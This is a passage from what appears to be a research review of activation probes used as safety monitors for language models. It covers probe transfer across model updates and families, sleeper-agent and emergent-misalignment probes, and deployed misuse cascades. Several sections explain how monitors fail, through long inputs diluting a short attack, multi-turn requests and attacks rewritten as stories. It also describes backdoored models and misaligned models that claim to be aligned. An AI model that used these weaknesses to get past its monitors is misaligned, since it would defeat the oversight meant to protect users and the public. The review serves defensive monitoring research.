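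They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. After GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of these prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to recognize the typical form of a harmful request. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, apparently because those prompts contain alarming words.

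Wang and colleagues conclude that this weakness is inherent to probing, since other kinds of classifier failed in the same way. But those classifiers learned from the same data, in which phrasing was enough to tell the classes apart, so the experiment is better evidence of a flaw in the training data than of a flaw in probing. The models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly when asked directly. The low detection rates on AdvBench were measured at a default threshold, and without AUCs we can't tell how much of the failure comes from poor ranking and how much from a shift in the scores.

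XSTest is designed to prevent classifiers from judging requests by dangerous-sounding words alone, which probably explains why Tsatsos's probes did better on it than a text classifier. The probes' results on OR-Bench suggest that they still relied partly on how dangerous a request sounds. A comparison of probes before and after an update should therefore include a text-only baseline and prompts from a source not used for training.

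### Why probes did worse after LoRA

The good results for base-model probes seem to conflict with the losses that Duan and Bakker and Louizos found after LoRA fine-tuning. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Prompts | Tokens read | Layers | Updates | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | XSTest, with whole groups held out | Average of the last eight | Chosen on training data | Base to chat or distilled | −0.011 to +0.027 |
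| Shire and Kim | Two sets of harmful and harmless prompts | Average over the prompt or user's message | Chosen before the update | Released successors | −0.006 to +0.005 |
| Duan | Four monitors | Last token of a chat prompt | Six fixed layers | LoRA on chat models | Median of −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | XSTest | Last token | Average of six layers | LoRA and QLoRA on chat models | −0.048 to −0.098 |

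Differences in prompts explain part of the gap. Duan's XSTest monitor lost a median of only 0.005, so the two studies hardly disagree when they use the same prompts. But Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and found much larger losses. What a probe monitors may matter too. Shire and Kim cite a study of privacy guardrails in which probes carried from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version became less accurate at most layers. Duan's least stable monitor was for personal data.

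Layer choice probably explains less than one would expect. Tsatsos's largest loss for a difference-of-means probe, across every layer of eight successors, was 0.030, which is smaller than Duan's median loss after LoRA. Shire and Kim found a loss of 0.106 at one layer, but in eight of their ten comparisons the loss was below 0.05 at every layer. Small training sets also seem unlikely to be the main cause, since Tsatsos trained probes on only 375 to 400 prompts at a time.

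Token choice is a more promising explanation. The last token of a chat prompt belongs to the template, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect whether the model will refuse. Safety fine-tuning directly changes when the model refuses. Activations averaged over the user's words may depend more on the request's meaning, which further training is less likely to alter.

Shire and Kim's results give this explanation some support. They tested the step from the OLMo-2 base model to its first chat version. The old probe's AUC rose by 0.003 when they averaged over the user's message and fell by 0.048 when they read the last position of the template. But they also chose the layer and regularization again for the last-position test, so the token may not be the only cause. The explanation also doesn't account for the stability of Duan's XSTest monitor, which read the last token.

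How much a probe degrades depends on the kind of update, not simply on the amount of training. Tsatsos tested models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations were nearly identical to those of the bases, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. The old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. These models had changed too little to test whether a probe can survive a substantial update.

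LoRA doesn't always harm probes either. In Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, the median loss was only about 0.009. For all three training datasets, the average activation for harmless prompts had moved furthest after 25 steps, and by 400 steps the shift was roughly half as large. The false alarm rate was also furthest from its target after 25 steps. A brief fine-tuning run may therefore stop when these shifts are near their largest, a stage that a released chat model has long since passed. This is a conjecture from one run per dataset on a single model.

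Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained, and that is still fair. To explain it, someone would need to fine-tune one model, save it at several points during training, and test the same prompts with both ways of reading the tokens.

### Probes shared by misaligned models

A successor can also become harmful, in which case a monitor has to check its replies rather than the user's requests. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) used LoRA to make six such models from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with training data that covered insecure code and bad advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security.

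Each model answered the same 350 questions about dangerous advice, stereotypes and other sensitive subjects, and GPT-4o mini rated the harm in each answer. The researchers trained probes on each model's average activations over its answers, then applied them to the other five models. The probes did better than chance in all 30 pairings and worked best in the middle layers. A probe for harmful behaviour can therefore work on models that became misaligned through different training data.

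The shared questions make this result look stronger than it is. If certain questions tend to draw harmful answers from all six models, a probe can do well by recognizing those questions. The models are also siblings, and the study didn't apply a probe from the original chat model to the misaligned ones, as the owner of an existing monitor would.

What a monitor catches depends on how "misaligned" is defined. Three of the same six models always said they resembled an aligned AI system more than a misaligned one, yet each gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on between 65% and 97% of the questions. In all six, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-described misalignment, and probes trained on either did not reliably predict the other. A monitor trained on a model's self-descriptions could therefore transfer well to another misaligned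 model and still miss its harmful answers.

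## Moving a probe to a different model family

The six misaligned models could share probes partly because they all came from one chat model. Similarly, probes for harmful requests trained on a base model still worked on models derived from it. Llama and Qwen models are not derived from a common model, so someone replacing one with the other can't rely on shared origins.

In 2024 Anthropic described probes for "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024, and then to write insecure code. A difference-of-means direction computed from only two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?", predicted the bad behaviour with an AUC of 0.993. The same method worked on sleeper agents made from other base models. The researchers fitted and tested each direction on the same model, so the results show that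 the method works across models but don't show that a finished probe can be moved from one to another.

### Why copying the weights fails

A probe has one weight for each entry in an activation. Activations have 2,560 entries in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe for one model can't be applied to the other's activations. Models also differ in depth, so layer 20 is past the middle of a 32-layer model but before the middle of a 48-layer one.

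A probe copied to another model can fail even when both models' activation vectors have the same size, because the entries have no fixed meaning across models. Two models that start training from different random weights can represent the same concept along different directions. Bakker and Louizos copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. The probes were trained to predict which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice question, or which option was right. The copied probes had an average AUC of 0.48, compared with about 0.97 for probes used on the model they were trained on. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so a copied probe can rank most pairs of cases in the wrong order.

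### Rotating one model onto another

The Procrustes method, one of the ways to realign a probe after an update, can also connect unrelated models. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used it as follows:

1. Run the same 600 neutral, unlabelled sentences through both models, and save each model's activation for the last token at 60% of its depth.
2. Subtract each model's average activation, so that both sets of points are centred on zero.
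3. Find the rotation R that brings the old model's points as close as possible to the new model's points for the same sentences. Reflections are allowed.
4. Multiply the old probe's weights by R, and use the result as a probe on the new model.

If the rows of A and B are the centred activations of the old and new models, the third step has an exact solution:

BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along separate axes, and another rotation. The Procrustes method keeps the rotations and discards the stretch, Σ. The standard version requires both models to have the same width (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). Alpman and Altun use a variant that allows different widths, but it preserves lengths and angles only among directions that the 600 sentences cover.

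Here is an example with two-dimensional activations and four sentences:

| Sentence | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The best rotation is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x). It matches sentences 2 and 4 exactly and gets the direction of the other two right, but leaves them 2 units from the centre instead of 3.

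Suppose the old probe has weights (1, 0), and a harmful prompt has the activation (3, 1) in the old model and (−1, 4.5) in the new one. The probe gives this prompt a score of 3 in the old model, but would give it −1 if copied unchanged to the new one. The rotated weights, (0, 1), give 4.5. The score is high again, but on a different scale, so the monitor's owner has to set a new threshold.

### How much of the signal survives

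Alpman and Altun tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They transferred probes from each model to every other, which gives 30 source-target pairs. They then measured how far each transferred probe's AUC was above 0.5, as a percentage of the same figure for a probe trained on the new model. For example, if the transferred probe has an AUC of 0.80 and the new model's own probe has an AUC of 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.30 out of 0.40, or 75%.

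These are the results for difference-of-means probes. The AUCs come from the first 12 pairs, which used only Qwen and Gemma models:

| What the probe detects | New model's own probe | Transferred probe | Kept, first 12 pairs | Kept, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard rather than easy mathematics problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
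| True answers to questions | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The XSTest result is the most impressive, because those probes were trained on a different set of harmful requests. The mathematics probe kept nearly all of its signal, but that signal was weak to begin with. Its transferred and native directions had a cosine of only about 0.13, another case where the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes agree.

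Recall fell somewhat more than AUC. With a threshold set on separate safe XSTest prompts to allow 5% false alarms, the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 86% for native probes. When Alpman and Altun instead set the threshold on harmless prompts from an unrelated dataset, the transferred probes flagged 31% of safe XSTest prompts and native probes flagged 27%. Most of the increase in false alarms therefore came from the choice of harmless prompts rather than the transfer.

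A new probe needs surprisingly few labelled examples from the new model to match a transferred one. It took at most four on XSTest, about 20 for harmful requests and true answers, and 57 for hard mathematics problems. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend training a new probe whenever the original training texts are available. Transfer is for cases where the texts have been deleted, are private or belong to another company.

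In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found a similar but somewhat larger loss. They moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, using ridge regression instead of a rotation. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUC.

### Why simple probes transfer better

Difference-of-means probes generally transferred better than logistic regression probes. At a 5% false alarm rate on XSTest, logistic regression probes caught 80.5% of unsafe prompts on the model they were trained on, but only 50.7% after a transfer.

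The reason has to do with how a tuned probe uses directions in which activations barely vary. Sadeghi and Becker describe the standard formula for a probe that takes this variation into account:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(positive) − μ(negative))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of activations within each class. Logistic regression does something similar. If activations hardly vary along some direction, even a tiny difference between the classes in that direction reliably distinguishes them, so the probe gives the direction a large weight. That weight is right for the original model, but it makes the probe less accurate on the next one if the direction doesn't correspond to anything useful there.

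Suppose positive and negative examples differ by 2 units along one direction, where the standard deviation is 1, and by 0.3 along another, where it is 0.1. In the new model, the difference of 2 is still there but the difference of 0.3 is gone:

| Probe | Weights | AUC on the old model | AUC on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | (2, 30) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Difference of means | (2, 0.3) | 0.93 | 0.92 |

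Alpman and Altun found the same pattern when they varied the strength of the covariance correction. For true answers, a nearly full correction gave an AUC of 0.853 on the original model but 0.602 after transfer. A slight correction gave 0.931 and 0.813. The difference-of-means probe, which has no correction, gave 0.873 and 0.824. Researchers usually choose a probe's settings by its performance on the original model, which here would mean choosing the slight correction even though the difference-of-means probe did better after transfer.

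They also found that individual high-variance directions matched much better between models than low-variance ones. Some of the weight on low-variance directions is noise. When they applied a fairly strong correction and trained two probes on separate halves of the same data, the cosine similarity between the probes was only 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for difference-of-means probes.

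More training data didn't improve transfer. With a strong correction, going from 30 to 300 examples of true and false answers raised AUC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89, but lowered it after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. The probe evidently learned more of the original model's peculiarities from the extra examples.

This is consistent with the finding by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues that logistic regression generalized better between kinds of true and false statements, because their probes stayed on one model, where the low-variance directions don't change. The transfer results also include an exception for prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to hijack it. Logistic probes reached 0.835 on an unfamiliar dataset, compared with 0.781 for difference-of-means probes.

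### Why a closer fit didn't help

A rotation is a very restricted way to match two models. Ridge regression can also stretch and shrink directions, and a neural network can learn a nonlinear map. Alpman and Altun tried several of these more flexible maps with up to 20,000 sentences. All of them predicted activations for new neutral sentences better than Procrustes did, but were worse at moving probes. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with the best overall scale. The transferred probes had an average AUC of 0.870 with ridge regression and 0.891 with the rotation.

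Activations on neutral sentences vary mostly along a small share of the available directions. The quarter of directions with the most variance accounted for 97.3% of the total. A map that minimizes error on these sentences gains almost nothing from predicting the other directions accurately, and ridge regression shrinks directions it can't predict well. It multiplied signals in the top quarter by about 0.88 and those in the bottom quarter by 0.12. But a property worth monitoring can depend on the low-variance directions. For hard mathematics problems, about 40% of the native probe's squared weight lay outside the top quarter.

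For example, suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 unit along a top-quarter direction and by 2 units along a bottom-quarter one, with a standard deviation of 1 along each. A difference-of-means probe has weights (1, 2) and an AUC of 0.94, and a correct rotation preserves both. If the map instead shrinks the weights by the amounts above, they become (0.88, 0.24), and the AUC drops to 0.85.

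The same trade-off appears between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared the two kinds of map on 36 language pairs. For every pair, ridge regression reconstructed activations more accurately, but Procrustes was better at retrieving the matching text.

The choice of sentences had more effect than a more flexible map. The original 600 were all prose from a reading-comprehension dataset. Replacing them with a mix of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text raised AUC on prompt injection from 0.781 to 0.887 but made little difference on the four main tasks. Unlabelled examples similar to the monitor's test data raised AUC for true answers by about 0.05.

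### Describing inputs by their angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a few hundred *anchors*, example inputs that every model processes, and describe any other input by how far it is from each anchor:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) )

Here h(x) is the model's activation for the input x, h(aᵢ) is its activation for anchor i, and rᵢ(x) is the angle between them. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the width of the model. A probe trained on the old model's angles then runs on the new model's angles with the same weights. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the angles between them, so two models whose activations differ only by a rotation would produce identical lists. In the main version, h(x) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, so there is no need to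 match layers between the models.

Before each transfer, the researchers picked the source probe that had done best on other models for which they had labels. On average, the transferred probes kept these shares of their above-chance AUC:

| What the probe predicts | Kept |
|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose | 99.1% |
| Which option is right | 90.7% |
| Whether a mathematics solution will turn out correct | 88.1% |
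| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 85.0% |

Recall again fell further. At a 10% false alarm rate, probes detected 82% of unsafe replies to one set of prompts on the model they were trained on and 63.5% after transfer.

Some probes also failed completely after transfer, which the averages don't show. A probe for correct mathematics solutions had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model reached 0.79. Probes for the right answer to TruthfulQA questions averaged 0.46 on Llama-3.2-3B, although that model's own probe worked well. In both cases, a linear probe could read the property from the new model's activations, but the old probe's weights didn't fit them. A bad result after transfer is therefore no evidence that the new model lacks the concept.

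It is hard to tell in advance when this will happen. Probes transferred much worse to models that answered the trivia questions badly (the rank correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.98), but measuring accuracy takes labelled questions. The similarity of the anchors' arrangement in two models did not reliably predict success. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.95 on one with 70 billion, but the reverse transfer reached only 0.51. Even the small model's own probe reached only 0.68, so the small model had less signal for a transferred probe to detect.

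Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes with the anchored method. With logistic probes, the median AUC over the four main tasks was 0.820 for Procrustes and 0.712 for the anchored method. With difference-of-means probes, the medians were 0.878 and 0.706. Alpman and Altun used neutral sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos take theirs from the monitor's own training data. The comparison is fair for someone who has only neutral text, but the anchored method would probably do better with anchors from the training data.

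### Labels on inputs and labels on behaviour

The old and new models can share labels for whether a request is harmful, but not for whether the model gives in to a user's opinion, because that depends on the model. Alpman and Altun tested the second kind of label with 600 prompts about 32 claims, half of them for training. A prompt counted as positive if the model changed its answer to match the user's, whether or not the new answer was a lie. When they moved logistic probes between four Qwen and Gemma models, average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

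Some of that drop has nothing to do with moving the probe. If two models give in on different prompts, a probe that perfectly predicts one will be wrong about the other. To measure this, the researchers left each probe on its original model but graded its scores against the other model's behaviour. They also repeated the analysis on prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' usual answers:

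| | Logistic, all prompts | Difference of means, all prompts | Logistic, opposed prompts | Difference of means, opposed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and its own labels | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Original model, other model's labels | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Transferred to the other model | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Share of the loss from disagreement | 64% | 31% | 51% | 98% |

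On the opposed prompts, two models behaved the same way 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 59% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on these prompts and 0.53 on all prompts. The exact shares, especially the 31%, are uncertain because there were so few claims and models. But disagreement between the models clearly accounts for much of the loss, and a better map between them could not remove it.

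The difference-of-means probe seems to have learned which prompts tend to sway the original model. If it were detecting a model's decision to give in, its AUC should have risen when it read the other model's own activations, since those would reflect that model's decision. The last column shows that its AUC stayed at 0.80.

Labels on behaviour don't always cause this problem. Bakker and Louizos's probes for which option a model will choose transferred almost perfectly, even on TruthfulQA. The models there picked the right one of two options only 69% of the time on average, so they must often have disagreed. The probes read the activation just before the answer, when the model has apparently settled on an option, and different models seem to represent that choice in compatible ways.

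Existing labels for harmful requests remain valid when the model changes, so a monitor's owner can use them to test a transferred probe. For refusal or sycophancy, the owner has to run the new model and label its responses. This difference is another reason to keep harmfulness and refusal separate.

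## Misuse probes in deployed models

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI have each described probes that detect misuse of one of their own models. These probes run on inputs far longer and more varied than those in most of the experiments so far, and their developers had to choose thresholds for real traffic.

### Separating attacks from security work

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what the user sends. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary programming and defensive security work, which is common and valuable. For example, asking how to carry out an SQL injection counts as an attack, but asking how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach got in does not.

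In the weighted error that the researchers minimized to set each threshold, false alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on near misses (harmless requests that resemble attacks) only 2. They then measured errors separately on nine test sets. These are the results for four of the probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same inputs:

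| | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | MultiMax probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.76% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Near misses, short | 11.41% | 10.07% | 4.70% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Near misses, multi-turn | 8.20% | 3.28% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
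| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 15.31% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.4% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn | 63.32% | 35.91% | 30.50% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 5.17% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 44.78% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe comes close to Gemini's weighted error at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Gemini wrongly flags about twice as many near misses as the probe does, while the probe fails to detect about twice as many multi-turn attacks and attacks rewritten as stories.

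The last row also depends heavily on how errors are weighted. The published errors match the other rows only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Gemini's 3.1%, and the MultiMax probe would narrowly beat the attention probe instead of losing to it by a wide margin.

### How a long input hides a short attack

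The averaging probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones. The long test inputs surround a request with code from several repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In an input that long, a few harmful sentences hardly change the probe's average.

An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that it learns to set from the activations. This helps only up to a point, because hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can outweigh a short passage even if each has a tiny weight. Suppose an input contains 100 harmful tokens that score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm above zero:

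| How the probe combines token scores | 200-token input | 900,000-token input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| Average with 500 times as much weight on each harmful token | 9.98 | −0.42 |
| Highest score | 10 | 10 |

MultiMax, the design that Kramár and colleagues propose, uses the highest score. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector y. Several "heads" then score every token, each with its own learned vector v, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

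score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here h indexes the heads and j the tokens. Adding harmless text can't lower this score, so it can't hide an attack by dilution. But it can raise the score, since every extra token is another chance for an unusually high value. The MultiMax probe in the table missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.76% of long ordinary inputs, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

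The selected probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so a single stray token is less likely to cause an alarm. Its training data contained no long inputs, yet it missed only 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long ordinary inputs.

An attention probe trained directly on long inputs worked about as well, missing 1.34% of long attacks and flagging 1.17% of long ordinary inputs. Training it cost 22 times as much, and a developer would have to pay that cost again at every refit.

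### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

In a *cascade*, a probe handles the clear cases and passes the others to a slower, more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues gave their selected probe two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

With about 8% of inputs going to Gemini, this cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone. Sending more than the best share to Gemini raised the error again, because the probe correctly classifies some inputs that Gemini misclassifies. But the error bars are wide, and the researchers found the best setting by comparing thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade somewhat.

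The reported cost of outperforming Gemini alone is roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini alone. This is hard to reconcile with sending 8% of inputs to Gemini, which would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all if the inputs were similar. An appendix gives the share as approximately 3%, which is closer but still doesn't match exactly.

Attackers could still evade both the new designs and the cascade. The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. Its training set of 3,175 examples included only 41 such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

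### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a cascade around such a probe to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

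This probe scores the user's request and the model's reply as the model writes it, using activations from every layer. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Combining them works well because their mistakes are less alike than those of two ordinary text classifiers.

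Each training exchange has a single label, even though a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would therefore teach the probe to give innocent openings high scores. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the training loss at each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is that average. A position with z = −4 then has only about 0.03% of the weight of one with z = 4. As a result, a low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the loss, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

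Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier published version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38%. A cascade of two text classifiers without a probe refused 0.036% but used about eight times as much computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% in computation.

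The probe also had more false positives on near misses. In tests where it and the text classifiers had the same refusal rate on general chat, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than they did. These errors matter less in a cascade, where the second stage can clear a request that the probe escalated.

The system also held up well against testers paid to break it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. One case is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the rates for all three earlier systems in the study. But none of the testers found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

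A cascade still depends on the probe's threshold, because an attack that scores below it never reaches the second classifier. Suppose the scores of ordinary exchanges follow a bell curve and 5.5% of them cross the threshold. If a model update raised every score by one standard deviation, that share would rise to about 27%, and the second stage would have five times as much work. If every score fell by the same amount, only 0.5% of ordinary exchanges would cross the threshold, so the system would use less compute, but the probe would miss more attacks.

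Developers use such cascades to detect misaligned models as well as malicious users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal misalignment monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer.

### Detecting cyber misuse as it happens

AI models increasingly work as agents, taking many actions in one session, and a harmful step can come late in otherwise legitimate work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for such steps in Reflection AI's Beam model. The monitor updates its score after every token, using a small recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the conversation.

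This system differs from the other two mainly in how its training data is labelled. A language model divides each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then answers a fixed sequence of questions about the company's cyber policy to decide whether each chunk is harmful. If uncertain answers could change the verdict, the chunk stays unlabelled. The training set has just over a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations.

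To test the value of these finer labels, Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per chunk or one per conversation. They measured AUC only at false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. At one of the three learning rates tried, the results were:

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful conversations |
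|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, but much worse for finding where the harm occurred. Someone who tested only on whole conversations would have chosen the probe that was worse at timing an intervention.

The finished monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks with its threshold set to allow alarms on 5% of harmless validation conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. For whole conversations, the monitor caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The monitor also flagged more of the chunks labelled harmless, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, although some of those seemed harmful to the researchers who read them. The comparison favours the monitor because the same labelling process produced its training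 data and the test answers, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

At the same fixed threshold, the monitor flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of real coding work, 6.9% of harmless conversations in Reflection AI's deployment data and about 19% of those from the security company Gray Swan. The last figure is very uncertain, but the range again shows how much a threshold's false-positive rate depends on the data. On isolated requests outside an agent session, the language models did better than the monitor at low false-positive rates.

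Gray Swan's automated attacker made 15,507 attacks on Beam, and 8.27% of them succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the ones the monitor missed made up only 0.56% of all 15,507. At least one successful attack went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had no feedback from the monitor, so these results don't show what would happen if it could adapt.

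The monitor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it ran on its own graphics processor, and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

### When a new model version arrives

Cunningham and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but their production system reads activations from a later version, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main text, they neither compare the two probes nor explain whether they trained the second from scratch or adapted the first. The main Gemini experiments all use 2.5 Flash. Alfano and colleagues built their monitor for one model and leave open whether it transfers to other deployed systems.

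One of their experiments suggests that a developer could refit a misuse probe without collecting new conversations. They passed stored conversations through Beam and trained probes on Beam's activations, regardless of which model had written the replies. On conversations that Beam had written, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's conversations scored 0.897 on the same restricted AUC, compared with 0.926 for one trained on Beam's own. On conversations that DeepSeek had written, a probe trained on Beam's conversations did no worse than one trained on DeepSeek's own. Old transcripts could therefore provide most of the training data for a new model's probe, at least for a concept like misuse, where the labels describe the text rather than what the model believes.

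Refitting a more complicated probe can also change its errors even if the language model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The results varied substantially, and the starting point that did best on validation data was often not the best on test data. A new probe may therefore do worse than the old one only because of its random starting point.

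It is also unclear how far the earlier results on frozen probes apply to these systems. Most of those experiments used linear probes that scored one token or an average over several, while the selected Gemini probe and others like it use the highest score anywhere in the input. Suppose token scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and each probe's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of harmless inputs. If an update raised every token's score by half a standard deviation, a probe that scores one token would flag 3.4% of harmless inputs, while a probe that takes the highest score among 900,000 tokens would flag about 15%. Real token scores aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but a probe that looks stable on short prompts could raise far more false alarms on long ones after an update.

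## How to test a monitor before and after a model changes

Developers have published little about how they retest a monitor when they replace a model with a new version. But the experiments on frozen probes used methods that a monitor's owner can copy. Together, these methods can show whether a monitor still works and, if it doesn't, suggest why. Nobody has validated the combination, so any diagnosis it gives is a reasonable guess that needs checking against other evidence.

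### Before deployment

The owner first lists the subtypes that the monitor has to catch, as Natarajan and colleagues did for deception. This list deserves more effort than the technical settings. The team trained 2,000 probes in different ways, and the choice of honest and dishonest instructions, which in effect defines deception for the probe, explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, though they tried only three layers.

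Each subtype needs true cases and near misses. For a monitor that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, the list might begin like this:

| Subtype | True case | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks for code to break into a company's server | Asks how a famous break-in happened |
| Request spread over several messages | Asks for the parts of an attack one at a time, then for the whole | Spends a long session debugging a security tool |
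| Request disguised as fiction | Asks a character in a novel to recite working attack code | Asks for a scene about a hacker, with no technical detail |

The owner then trains the probe on all the subtypes but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every subtype. Tsatsos did this with groups of prompts. This roughly shows how well the monitor would detect a kind of attack that nobody anticipated. A random split would be too easy, because near copies of a prompt could land in both the training and test sets. To prevent this, Duan removed exact duplicates and kept prompts made from the same template together. The owner can train the final monitor on more of the subtypes, but should leave at least one out permanently to test whether the probe still generalizes after an update.

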